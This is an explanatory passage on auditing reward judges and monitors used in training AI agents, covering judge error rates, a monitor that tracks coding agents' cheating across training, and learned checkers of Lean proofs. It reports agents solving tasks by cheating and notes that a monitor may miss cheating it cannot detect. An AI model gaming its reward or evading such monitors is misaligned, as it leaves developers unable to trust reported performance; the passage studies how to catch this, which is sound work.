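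Graded rewards also require comparing the average score of successful attempts with that of failed ones. For pass-or-fail rewards, the difference between these averages is Youden's index. Agnihotri and Kapoor recorded whether every training answer matched the answer key, including in runs where this did not affect the reward. In a run on hard problems with only the judge's reward, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge considered correct) stayed at 9% to 10%, so an audit that tracked only this rate would have found nothing unusual. But the judge's average estimate of the chance of success was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17. With credit for progress included, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a difference of only 0.32.

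Developers have to repeat the audit because new exploits can appear as the agent improves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that samples attempts from the current model after each training interval and adds recurring forms of cheating to those a monitor checks for. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents solved with detected cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved without it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures come from the same monitor that was used in training, so they may miss cheating that it can't detect. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing the trained model independently of its reward model for this reason.

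Training sometimes produces data for auditing a learned scorer without extra work. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the verdicts of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean and the model score each batch in parallel. Training uses the Lean verdicts that arrive before the predictions are ready, and the predictions for the remaining proofs. This shortened training steps by about 31%, with a success rate of 62.2% instead of 62.4%. The completed checks show how often the model is right, but only on proofs that Lean can check quickly. When the researchers gave Lean more time on proofs that had exceeded its limit, 58.1% of those it resolved were valid.

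Audits of desktop tasks have a similar gap, because verified tasks tend to involve files, settings and databases, while a judge is most useful for open-ended work such as choosing a hotel. A low error rate on verified tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on open-ended ones, so developers also need human labels for a sample of the open-ended attempts. If they retrain the judge on the audit tasks, they need new tasks for the next audit, because the judge may have learned the old ones without becoming more accurate on others.
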